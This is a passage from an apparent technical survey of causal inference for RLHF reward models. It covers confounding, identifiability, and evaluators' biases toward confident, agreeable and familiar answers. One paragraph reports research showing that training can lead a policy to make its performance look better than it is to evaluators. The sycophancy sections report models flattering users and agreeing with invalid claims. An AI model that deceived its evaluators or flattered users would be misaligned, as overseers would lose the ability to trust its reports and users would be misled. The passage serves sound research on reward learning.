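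The test with the correlation reversed used only pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, which gave a correlation of −0.8.

| Training correlation | Accuracy, similar pairs | Accuracy, reversed pairs | Gap in points | Training pairs where the scores disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 4.8 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% | 6.3 | 40% |
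| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 8.1 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 9.8 | 14% |

The last column is an approximation from a formula in the paper, ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, which assumes normally distributed scores. It explains most of the pattern. If one answer is better on both scores, any positive weights predict the same winner, so the pair can't help determine the right weights. Only pairs where the scores disagree are informative, and at a correlation of 0.9 there are about 2,200 of them. In the full dataset, where the correlation is 0.63, about 28% of pairs are informative.

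Accuracy on similar pairs falls by only 1.7 points over the whole range, so a developer who looked only at that column would see almost nothing wrong. Accuracy on reversed pairs falls from 64.5% to 57.8%, which is a better measure of the damage than the gap between similar and reversed pairs. Part of that gap exists even with uncorrelated training data, probably because pairs with conflicting scores are more evenly matched.

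Kobalczyk and van der Schaar do not think this is a failure of identification, because the training data still contained pairs with conflicting scores, and with enough of those pairs, a model could learn the weights precisely. In an ordinary regression on two measured features with correlation ρ, the variance of each estimated coefficient is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated. This factor is 1.6 at a correlation of 0.6, 5.3 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. A developer can compensate for a correlation of 0.9 with about five times as much data, but no amount of data can separate the two features' effects when the correlation is exactly 1.

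Scarcity may not explain all of the loss. Apart from ties, the labels contained no noise, so a model that could recover both scores from the text should have predicted nearly every choice, but the best accuracy was 69.3%. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained a small network on fixed text representations from the language model Llama-3-8B, and these may not contain enough information to recover the scores. In that case, truthfulness is partly an omitted variable, and some of the loss would persist even with unlimited data. Repeating the experiment with many more pairs at the same correlations would help distinguish the two explanations, because a loss due to scarcity should shrink.

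### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Even an unlimited dataset with no confounding and every combination of features leaves some properties of the reward undetermined. One of these, an amount added to the reward that depends only on the prompt, is harmless, but others are not.

Preference data can reveal more about the size of reward differences when evaluators sometimes make mistakes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain possible after infinitely many comparisons. If people always choose the better answer, the data give only the order of the answers, so rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for three answers fit exactly as well as 100, 1 and 0. But with β = 1 and a starting model that gives the three answers equal probability, the optimal policy gives the best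 answer 67% of the time under the first reward function and practically always under the second. If people err as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, more often when the answers are closer in reward, the error rate shows how close they are. This inference depends heavily on the assumed form of the errors, as Skalse and colleagues stress.

Evaluators' attention makes matters worse. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a choice depends on the reward difference, on how much attention the evaluator pays to it, and on a default, meaning the answer the evaluator leans towards anyway. Roughly,

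log-odds of choosing A = attention × (reward of A − reward of B) + default lean towards A.

Suppose 73% of evaluators choose the more confident answer, which gives log-odds of 1. The confident answer may be better by one point, with full attention and no default, or better by two points, with half the attention. It may also be worse by one point, with a default lean of 2 towards confident answers. The paper proves that for any candidate reward there are defaults that reproduce the data exactly. Neither a larger model nor a prior over rewards can resolve this by itself. If there are no defaults but attention can vary between pairs, the data still show which answer in a compared pair has the higher reward, but not by how much.

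Differences between evaluators can also disappear from pairwise data. For example, half of one population might rank three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, while in a second population all six orders are equally common. If each person judges one pair, every comparison in both populations splits 50:50. Full rankings would distinguish the populations, because only two of the six orders would occur in the first. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that when evaluators differ, pairwise choices do not identify the distribution of their preferences, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. Splitting the rankings that Ouyang and colleagues collected into anonymous pairs therefore loses information.

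Comparisons also cannot rank items that they do not connect. If two chess clubs never play each other, games within each club cannot show which is stronger. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) states the corresponding condition that, once the overall level is fixed, the scores are identified if a chain of comparisons links all the items. In RLHF, evaluators compare answers to the same prompt, so only shared features link answers to different prompts, as *ResponseRank* (2025) points out. A reward model trained on history questions can score medical answers, but only by assuming that features such as confidence affect the reward equally in both subjects. In Rawat's account too, the data identify only reward differences on the comparisons they cover.

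The theory of how people choose also affects what the data identify. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, contrast two theories for tasks with many steps. People may compare segments of behavior by the total reward in each, or by how far each departs from the best possible decisions. With unlimited data, preferences of the second kind identify a reward with the right optimal policies, while preferences of the first kind can fail to do so. The two theories predict the same preferences between complete answers to a single prompt, because both answers start at the same point and run to the end. The choice of theory matters when evaluators compare unfinished answers or single turns of a conversation.

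Skalse and colleagues consider ambiguity in the reward harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in that use. An unknown constant added to all of a prompt's rewards is therefore harmless for training a policy, but uncertainty about whether evaluators value accuracy or confidence is not, because the resulting policies would produce different answers.

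### Identification under weaker conditions

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Data from several environments may identify the causes even where one dataset would not. The worked example can show how. There, the coefficient of 0.7 mixed the effect of confidence with that of accuracy. Suppose the same evaluators also rate answers from a second language model, whose confidence is a poorer guide to its accuracy, with a correlation of 0.1 instead of 0.5. The coefficient in the new data is 0.3. If fact-checkers establish the two correlations on separate samples of answers, there are two equations:

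0.7 = c + 0.5a and 0.3 = c + 0.1a.

They give a = 1.0 for accuracy and c = 0.2 for confidence, which are the true effects, even though nobody measured the accuracy of any rated answer. Without the fact-checkers, the change from 0.7 to 0.3 would still suggest that the coefficient is not simply the effect of confidence.

The calculation needs evaluators who weigh accuracy and confidence the same way in both datasets. Otherwise, a difference in taste could explain the change in the coefficient. The correlations must also differ between the datasets, or the second equation repeats the first. Skalse and colleagues prove a related result: combining two sources of data leaves less ambiguity than using either alone, provided each resolves some ambiguity that the other doesn't. They add that most kinds of feedback share similar ambiguities within a single environment, so a new environment may help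 more than a new kind of feedback. Lamparth and colleagues are more pessimistic about preference data alone, and list interventions, trusted labels and assumptions about what stays constant between datasets as ways to go further.

### Questions to put to a dataset

Anyone who wants to read a reward causally can start with these questions:

- Who wrote the prompts, and did chance decide who judged the answers? If people judged answers to their own questions, find out what the dataset records about them and whether each group judged each kind of prompt.
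- Could anything besides the texts have changed the label? A record of the order in which evaluators saw the answers makes it possible to check.
- Which missing cause would do the most damage? It will be something that evaluators care about and that tends to accompany the feature of interest. Fact-checking a few hundred answers may teach more than another 100,000 comparisons.
- How many pairs set the two features against each other? Count them within each topic, because a moderate correlation overall can hide a topic that has none.
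- Does the conclusion need an order, a size or a comparison between prompts? A size requires an assumption about evaluators' errors and attention, and a comparison between prompts requires features that work the same way in both.
- What data would make the rival explanations predict different choices? If nobody can name any, the causal reading rests on assumption alone.

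## Find out what human evaluators respond to

Researchers study evaluators in two ways. In correlational studies, they measure properties of answers in existing comparisons and see which ones predict the choice. In experiments, they produce answers that differ in a chosen property and ask people to judge them. Correlational studies use the same judgments that reward models learn from, but they have the same problem of omitted causes as the worked example. Experiments reduce this problem but rarely eliminate it, because rewriting a text to change one property usually changes others, as Fong and Grimmer warned about campaign advertisements.

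### Confidence

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) is an early study of how confident wording affects judgments of language models' answers. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. In a first experiment, one group of crowdworkers rated 900 answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and a second group marked ten kinds of error in the same answers. In a regression of the ratings on the errors, refusals of reasonable requests had the largest weight, while factual errors and misstatements of the prompt had much less. The raters may have cared little about factual errors or failed to notice them, or the second group may have marked them too unreliably for the regression to pick up their effect.

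The second experiment examined whether tone affects which errors people notice. Hosking and colleagues put a hidden preamble, an instruction that evaluators could not see, in front of the prompt. One preamble told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another asked for a cautious and uncertain response, as if the model were unfamiliar with the topic. Two more asked for simple or complex language, and a baseline had no such instruction. Five models produced 1,500 outputs in total. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated overall quality, marked errors, and rated assertiveness and complexity. To estimate the true error rates, the authors themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error. With refusals excluded, the rates of factual errors were:

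| Version | Marked by crowdworkers | Found by the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The instructions asked crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they marked errors at less than a quarter of the authors' rate in every version except the cautious one. They marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the authors found about twice as many as in the cautious ones. The crowdworkers' rate was 57% of the authors' rate for cautious answers and 9% for assertive answers.

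The authors' percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so few that chance could explain the difference between the two. The authors also admit that their annotations are not strictly unbiased. The crowdworkers' figures are less subject to chance, with about 300 outputs per version before exclusions, and they show the opposite difference.

Hosking and colleagues also found that assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68 across the outputs, and complexity and quality at 0.53. They could not determine the causal direction. People may rate an answer highly because it sounds assertive, or find it assertive because it is good. A third possibility is that a model tends to write both well and assertively about subjects it knows.

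The preambles should help because the researchers controlled them. The assertive preamble raised perceived quality slightly, and the cautious one produced the worst-rated answers. But the cautious preamble changed much more than the tone. It raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter, with fewer factual claims to get wrong. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious preamble said it didn't know much about that but could explain ordinary gin. If an evaluator prefers a sloe gin recipe to this reply, that isn't evidence that they prefer confident answers.

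Excluding refusals doesn't fully solve the problem. If the model mostly refused difficult prompts, the remaining cautious answers are to easier prompts, so their true error rate would be lower. (Hosking and colleagues report that including refusals barely changes their conclusions.) The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people overlook errors in assertive answers, but weaker evidence that they like assertive wording for its own sake.

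Asking people to judge accuracy separately from style has limited benefit. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that the same model had written to a different prompt. Such an answer is irrelevant but no less true. The crowdworkers were instructed to judge facts regardless of the prompt, but they still marked these answers as less factual. People who think an answer is bad seem to also find faults it does not have.

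*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to assess political statements that PolitiFact had already fact-checked, and compared the model's internal certainty with how assertive its explanations sounded to people. The two were only weakly correlated, and when the model was unsure, its explanations were far too assertive. The study did not replicate the preamble experiment and covered only political claims, but it suggests that a confident tone is often a poor guide to what a model knows.

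### When evaluators cannot see accuracy

Evaluators can reward confidence without liking it. Suppose, as an illustration, that they want to rate each answer purely by its accuracy A, but have time only for a quick check. The result of the check equals A plus an unrelated error with variance 0.75. They also know from experience that accuracy and confidence C correlate at 0.5, as in the worked example, where both had variance 1. Their best estimate of accuracy is

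0.5 × (result of the check) + 0.25 × C.

An analyst who measured accuracy perfectly and regressed the ratings on accuracy and confidence would find a coefficient of 0.25 on confidence. This is slightly more than the 0.2 that came from taste in the worked example, although these evaluators have no taste for confidence. If they cannot check accuracy at all, their best estimate of it is 0.5 × C, so the coefficient is 0.5 on confidence and zero on accuracy, even though they care only about accuracy.

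Telling these evaluators to ignore tone would make their ratings worse, because they would lose a useful clue to accuracy. They need better tools or more time. A developer can find out which explanation applies by giving a random half of the evaluators a reliable fact-check of both answers. The preference for confident answers should disappear in that half if evaluators were using confidence to guess at accuracy, but remain if they like confident wording itself.

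Guessing an answer's quality from its confidence works only as long as the two are correlated. If someone rewrites an answer to be two units more confident without changing its content, evaluators who add a quarter of a point per unit of confidence will rate it half a point higher, though it is no better. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse the general problem by modelling evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did and choose according to what they believe happened. They prove that, under some conditions, training on such feedback leads to a policy that makes its performance look better than it is, or that goes to unnecessary lengths to make a good impression, even when the evaluators are neither careless nor vain.

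Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested how well people can judge accuracy without fact-checking tools. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of answers, in which one answer corrected the user and explained why, and the other argued persuasively for the misconception. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, defined as those the language model Claude 2 gave a higher probability of being true.

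Sharma and colleagues call the false answers sycophantic, but the crowdworkers who judged them were not the users who held the misconceptions. Their mistakes therefore come from failing to recognise a false argument, and have little to do with enjoying agreement. The false answers were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers generated 4,096 for each misconception and used the one that a model of human preferences scored highest. Ordinary wrong answers would probably fool people less often.

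### Agreement and politeness

The same paper contains the best-known correlational evidence on agreement. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. Each comparison gave a value of −1, 0 or +1. A logistic regression on these values predicted 71.3% of evaluators' choices in pairs held out from training. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%.

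No feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points when the other features were held fixed. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

The regression controls for truthfulness only as GPT-4 judged it, so the coefficient on agreement may still include part of the effect of accuracy. Users are presumably right about much of what they say, so answers that agree with them will often be accurate. Some of the evaluators' apparent preference for agreement could therefore be a preference for accuracy.

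In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined the labels in three datasets to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. The datasets were HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, which records real users' votes between two models' answers; and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. A language model classified the users' claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on, then scored each answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). Its judgments of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched those of human judges for about 92% of nearly 400 examples.

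The table gives, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which evaluators preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Users' claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
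| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties, which count as zero, were the most common result in all three datasets. Among the pairs that differed in agreeableness, evaluators chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues analysed, the margin is much larger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones, which fits the suspicion that accuracy accounts for part of the earlier coefficient. Accuracy cannot explain the pattern in Chatbot Arena, where users favoured agreement most strongly when their moral or interpersonal claims were invalid. One plausible reason is that they were voting on answers to their own messages, whereas HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only judged as if they had written the requests. The datasets also differ in their prompts, models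 and instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one difference. These margins also don't control for other properties of the answers. The two answers in a Chatbot Arena vote usually come from different models, and the more agreeable one may be better in other ways.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even when a dataset rewards agreement because the claims in it are valid, it may teach a model a general link between agreement and reward. This is the same problem as the coefficient of 0.7, with agreement in place of confidence.

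Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people want more agreement from chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss personal matters with three unlabelled chatbots, in random order. One supported the user's views, one stayed neutral and one questioned them. When asked which they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the supportive one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the questioning chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

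In another of their experiments, 391 people rated the support they had received from either the supportive or the neutral chatbot. The supportive one scored higher for emotional support, recognition of the person's strengths, and certainty about what to do. The two did not differ significantly on practical advice or new perspectives. The wording of the evaluator's question therefore matters a great deal. If developers ask which answer is better and accept any reason, the same label will reflect both feeling understood and receiving good advice.

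Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) also found that people rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. Conlon and Schwardmann, in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), note that Cheng and colleagues measured the effect on people's willingness to repair a conflict by comparing a sycophantic chatbot with an anti-sycophantic one. This choice of comparison matters. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes further experiments in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased.

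In Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment, by contrast, people rated a more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower. About 1,500 people each completed ten of thirty decision tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or choosing an investment. They first said which way they were leaning. In some tasks they then talked to either a baseline chatbot, designed to resemble ordinary consumer products, or a version with an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning, without knowing which they had. On a five-point scale, they rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later task, though this difference was only marginally significant. These effects are tiny. For comparison, switching from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5.2 raised the usefulness rating by 0.18 points.

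But the baseline was already sycophantic: 62% of the considerations it mentioned supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the stronger version. Conlon and Schwardmann were therefore comparing support with more support, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues compared support with neutrality. Both results would make sense if people like agreement only up to a point, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to that point. If so, a regression with a single coefficient for agreement would give different estimates depending on how agreeable the answers in the data are.

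The subject matter may also explain some of the disagreement, since people may want sympathy about a quarrel and facts about an investment. The added instruction that made the chatbot more sycophantic also made it mention fewer objective facts and give the right answer less often in tasks that had one. People could enjoy the extra agreement and still rate the conversation lower because it was less informative.

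It also flattered users more in all thirty tasks, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of agreement from that of pleasant wording. Ibrahim and colleagues come closer to separating them by giving three chatbots the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, and varying only how they were told to respond to the user's views. People's preference for the supportive chatbot is therefore hard to attribute to pleasant wording alone, although a chatbot that agrees probably sounds warmer even under the same instructions.

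None of this measures the effect of politeness itself, which requires an experiment that varies politeness and agreement separately. Suppose a user writes, incorrectly, that Jacob Zuma is the president of South Africa. A reply can agree warmly, agree curtly, correct the user kindly or correct the user bluntly. Comparing the two corrections gives the effect of politeness when content is the same. Comparing the two polite replies mixes the effect of agreement with the effect of accuracy, because the claim is false. The experiment therefore also needs true claims in half of the prompts, which makes eight combinations. Averaging the effect of agreeing over true and false claims separates it from accuracy, and the difference between the effects for true and false claims gives the value that evaluators place on accuracy.

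### Familiarity

Psychologists have several reasons to expect a preference for familiar text. People come to like things more after merely being exposed to them, and they tend to judge statements that are easy to process as truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that preference data contain such a bias, which they call typicality bias. They write the reward as

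r(x, y) = true reward + α × log(probability of y under the base model) + a term for the prompt alone.

The base model is a language model that has only been through its initial training on a large body of text. It assigns high probability to conventional wording, so Zhang and colleagues use the probability it assigns to an answer to measure how typical that answer is. If α is positive, people favour the more typical of two equally good answers.

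They estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They then used logistic regression to predict which answer had the higher helpfulness rating from the difference in average log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of a word). The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. If one answer is more typical by one standard deviation, its chance of receiving the higher rating rises from 50% to about 59%. When they used all 28,283 pairs and added the difference in correctness as a second variable, the estimates were smaller, at 0.46 and 0.49.

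Matching on correctness improves on a raw correlation, but α measures a taste for familiarity only if correctness captures everything else that makes an answer helpful, which it probably doesn't. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more probable under the base model and more useful than a muddled one with the same facts, and α will include that difference in usefulness. People also rate the correctness, and they miss errors more often in some styles of writing than in others. The base model's probability reflects what is common in text at large, so it doesn't measure what a particular evaluator has read.

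Zhang and colleagues repeated the check with four more datasets, without matching on correctness. The base model gave the preferred answer a higher probability in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the model. They sampled 2,500 pairs from each dataset, so the lowest figure is within sampling error of 50%. GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets, and the labels in another came from a mixture of sources, so those two datasets are weak evidence about people.

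Typicality bias matters because of what optimisation could do with it. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy raises the base model's probabilities to the power

γ = 1 + α / β,

before the true reward has its effect. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7. If two jokes are equally good and the base model is twice as likely to tell the first, the optimised policy would tell it about 100 times as often. Zhang and colleagues see this as a cause of mode collapse, where a model keeps giving nearly the same answer.

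However, that calculation exaggerates the effect because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the estimates of α come from the average per token. For answers of 100 tokens each, the estimate must first be divided by 100. Then γ is only 1.057, and the policy would tell the first joke 2.1 times as often as the second instead of twice as often. Typicality bias can still matter when answers differ greatly in how conventional they are, but these estimates do not show that it turns small differences into large ones. Trained models also do not all lack variety, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some are more diverse than the text they are meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset.

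Researchers could test whether mere exposure to a style makes evaluators prefer it. They would show a random half of the evaluators several texts in an unusual style, then ask everyone to compare answers in that style with plainer versions of the same content. Both groups would judge the same answers, so any difference in their choices beyond chance would come from the exposure.

### Auditing one's own labels

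A developer can apply the same methods to a private dataset. Sharma and colleagues' regression is a good template, and a language model can now do most of the labelling. For each pair, the model should record which answer is longer, more accurate, more confident, more polite, more agreeable and more conventional. People should label a few hundred of the same pairs so that the developer can see how reliable the model's labels are for each feature. Neither the model nor the people should know which answer the evaluator chose.

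Someone other than the original evaluators should supply these labels, because asking people about a property changes how much weight they give it. When Hosking and colleagues had crowdworkers check for specific errors before giving an overall rating, the ratings became more closely tied to those errors.

With a fixed list of features, developers can only test what someone already suspected. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find features without a list. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts each text's numerical representation into a few active features from a large set. A language model then describes each feature in words. The method first finds how the two answers in a pair tend to differ, and then which of those differences predict the choice. Across seven datasets, a small number of readable features accounted for most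 of what an ordinary reward model could predict. Some had opposite effects in different datasets. For example, Reddit users liked jokes and informality, but HH-RLHF's annotators did not. Developers who search for features this way should estimate each feature's effect on pairs not used in the search, because otherwise some effects will look large by chance.

Fitting the regression with and without each doubtful feature shows which other coefficients depend heavily on whether it is included. Features that nearly overlap should be reported together, as Sharma and colleagues did for the user's stated and implied beliefs, whose separate effects they considered unreliable. The regression should also allow for turning points. Hosking and colleagues' raters preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem, which a single coefficient for length would hide. For agreement with the user, the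 pairs should be split by whether the user was right, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did.

A regression that passes these checks still shows only correlation. The features with the largest coefficients, or those that would do the most harm if evaluators do reward them, need an experiment in which people compare an answer with a rewritten version.

Such experiments are affordable. About 540 independent judgments give an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point effect, the largest that Sharma and colleagues found, at the usual 5% significance level. For a 10-point effect, about 190 are enough. Judgments by the same person, or of the same pair, are not independent, so it is better to spread them over many people and prompts. Someone should also check the rewrites for changes in content before evaluators see them. If the more confident version has lost a caveat that mattered, the experiment has the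 same fault as the cautious preamble.

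## Look for causes that lie in the evaluator

A rewriting experiment measures how evaluators respond to changes in the text. But the labels also depend on who judged which prompt, who chose to respond at all, and what state they were in. A reward model's input usually contains none of this information.

### When evaluators write their own prompts

When people judge answers to their own prompts, their traits can act as a confounder, as the medical experts' taste for jargon did. In that example, 40% of all evaluators would have chosen the jargon answer, but 67.5% of the recorded choices favoured it, because experts wrote three quarters of the prompts.

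Random assignment would bring the recorded share down to 40%, but the evaluators would still disagree. Because 80% of the experts want the jargon and 70% of the others don't, a single score will disappoint one group. Better estimation can't settle which group to serve. Confounding is a different problem, because it raises the recorded share to 67.5%, which overstates how many evaluators want the jargon.

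Whether that matters depends on how the developer will use the score. If experts also write three quarters of such prompts after the model's release, 67.5% is the right forecast for the people who will read the answers. The forecast will be wrong if the mix of people writing such prompts changes. For example, patients might paste in sentences from hospital letters, which read like experts' questions, and get answers in jargon that most patients would reject.

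Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this kind of confounding in a simulation based on HH-RLHF. Each evaluator's goal was either helpfulness or harmlessness, and the prompts came in two corresponding types. They varied how closely the goal matched the prompt type, from random pairing to a perfect match. They then tested the reward models on mismatched examples, such as an evaluator concerned with harmlessness judging answers to an ordinary request for help.

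They compared three architectures. The base model is an ordinary reward network. The multihead model computes one shared representation of the text and passes it to a separate output for each goal, so that the two kinds of evaluator no longer have to share a score. The adversarial model goes further and tries to keep the evaluator's goal out of the shared representation. It trains two parts against each other:

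- A classifier tries to guess the evaluator's goal from the representation.
- The shared network learns to predict the evaluators' choices while making the classifier's guesses as poor as possible.

If the classifier can do no better than chance, the two types of prompt are indistinguishable to the rest of the model. The harmlessness output may then apply what it learned from provocative prompts to ordinary ones.

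The method needs a record of each evaluator's goal. Without it, the classifier has no correct labels to train on, and we can't tell which output a given choice should update. HH-RLHF provides this record by separating its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, but few datasets record something like whether an evaluator is a doctor.

When the evaluator's goal always matched the prompt type, all three architectures fell below 55% accuracy on mismatched examples, barely better than guessing. The overlap condition fails in this case because no evaluator concerned with harmlessness had judged an ordinary prompt. The adversarial penalty can't make up for that and may do damage, because a representation that hides the goal must also hide the prompt type, and a good reward model needs to distinguish a request for a cake recipe from a request for a bomb recipe. The real HH-RLHF dataset is close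 to this extreme, since the crowdworkers who judged harmlessness were mostly trying to provoke harmful answers.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Random assignment does not determine how a single score combines the judgments of evaluators who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for any information that affects evaluators' judgments but is not given to the reward model, such as an evaluator's identity, mood or goal. They prove that if evaluators compare every pair of answers equally often, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks the answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the share of evaluators who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers.

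Suppose 60% of evaluators are laypeople and 40% are experts. They judge three answers to a medical question: a plain one, a mixed one that adds a technical note, and one written entirely in jargon. From best to worst, laypeople rank them plain, mixed, jargon, while experts rank them mixed, jargon, plain.

| Answer | Preferred to plain | Preferred to mixed | Preferred to jargon | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
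| Plain | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mixed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Jargon | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The plain answer beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but the mixed answer gets the highest score. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these shares scores the mixed answer at about 0.31, the plain one at 0 and the jargon one at −1.24. It predicts that 58% of evaluators prefer the mixed answer to the plain one, but only 40% do. If the developers had left out the jargon answer, the plain answer would have come first.

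The mixed answer may well be a sensible compromise, but the developers did not choose this voting rule and may not know that it makes the ranking of two answers depend on a third. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that evaluators can also exploit the rule. If the laypeople falsely report preferring jargon to the mixed answer, the mixed answer's count drops to 40%, and the plain answer wins with 60%.

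Comparisons also don't record how strong people's preferences are. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, matters enormously to a few users and mildly annoys the rest. If including it gives 10 points to each of the 20% of users with low incomes and takes one point from each of the others, it adds 1.2 points on average, but 80% of the comparisons go against it.

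Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons like these, however many there are. The learned ranking does match it when hidden context acts like random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every answer. Mismatches arise from answers that particular groups care about much more than others do.

Their remedy starts by detecting hidden context with distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a spread of possible scores instead of a single one. A summary statistic, r², estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the text, and they attribute the rest to hidden context. They tested the method on HH-RLHF by training on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels, or both without recording which was which. They also trained ordinary reward models on the same data and measured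 how often these models scored a jailbroken answer (harmful content drawn out by a trick prompt) above a safe one.

| Training labels | Jailbroken answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 |

The drop in r² to 0.53 correctly shows that the combined labels mix two criteria, but the value itself is harder to interpret. A second version of the method, which represents the spread differently, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same three datasets, and its 0.53 was for harmlessness alone. Developers can use r² to compare datasets under one version, but they can't tell from a low value which hidden cause is responsible.

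### Feedback from ordinary use

Unlike paid evaluators, who respond to whatever they are given, ordinary users choose what to read and then whether to click, copy or vote. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) gives the example of people who use hate speech. They are more likely both to engage with hateful posts and to rate them highly, so the average rating of a hateful post overstates what readers in general would think of it.

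If chance decides who reads what, this problem disappears. Lin and colleagues then estimate how well a new policy's texts would be received by weighting each rating by

probability of the text under the policy / probability that the experiment assigned it.

If the policy writes a text three times as often as the experiment showed it, that text counts three times. The experiment must have had some chance of showing every text the policy might write. Adding a model that predicts ratings makes the estimate less noisy, and this model can be trained on ordinary confounded data. Errors in the model do not bias the estimate, because the experiment's probabilities of showing each text are known.

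Companies have far more logs than experiments, and Wang, Pan and colleagues, in *CausalRM*, try to correct the logs directly, treating two faults separately. Some feedback is wrong, for instance because someone pressed the wrong button, so they change the loss function to allow for such errors. Feedback also comes disproportionately from people with strong feelings about an answer. To correct for that, they estimate the propensity, the probability that a user gives feedback on an answer, and give more weight to feedback on answers that rarely receive any. Policies trained with the resulting reward models improved by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

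Weighting of this kind works well when the propensity depends on the answer. If 20% of users vote on recipes and 2% vote on messages of condolence, weights of 5 and 50 restore the balance. It works less well when the decision to vote depends on what the user thought of the answer. Suppose 1,000 people read an answer, and 600 like it and 400 don't. If 5% of the satisfied readers and 20% of the dissatisfied ones vote, the log contains 30 votes for and 80 against, which is 27% approval instead of 60%. The answer's overall propensity is 11%, and giving all 110 votes the same weight of 1/0.11 leaves approval at 27%. Weights of 20 for the satisfied and 5 for the dissatisfied would recover the 60%, but finding those weights requires asking the people who didn't vote.

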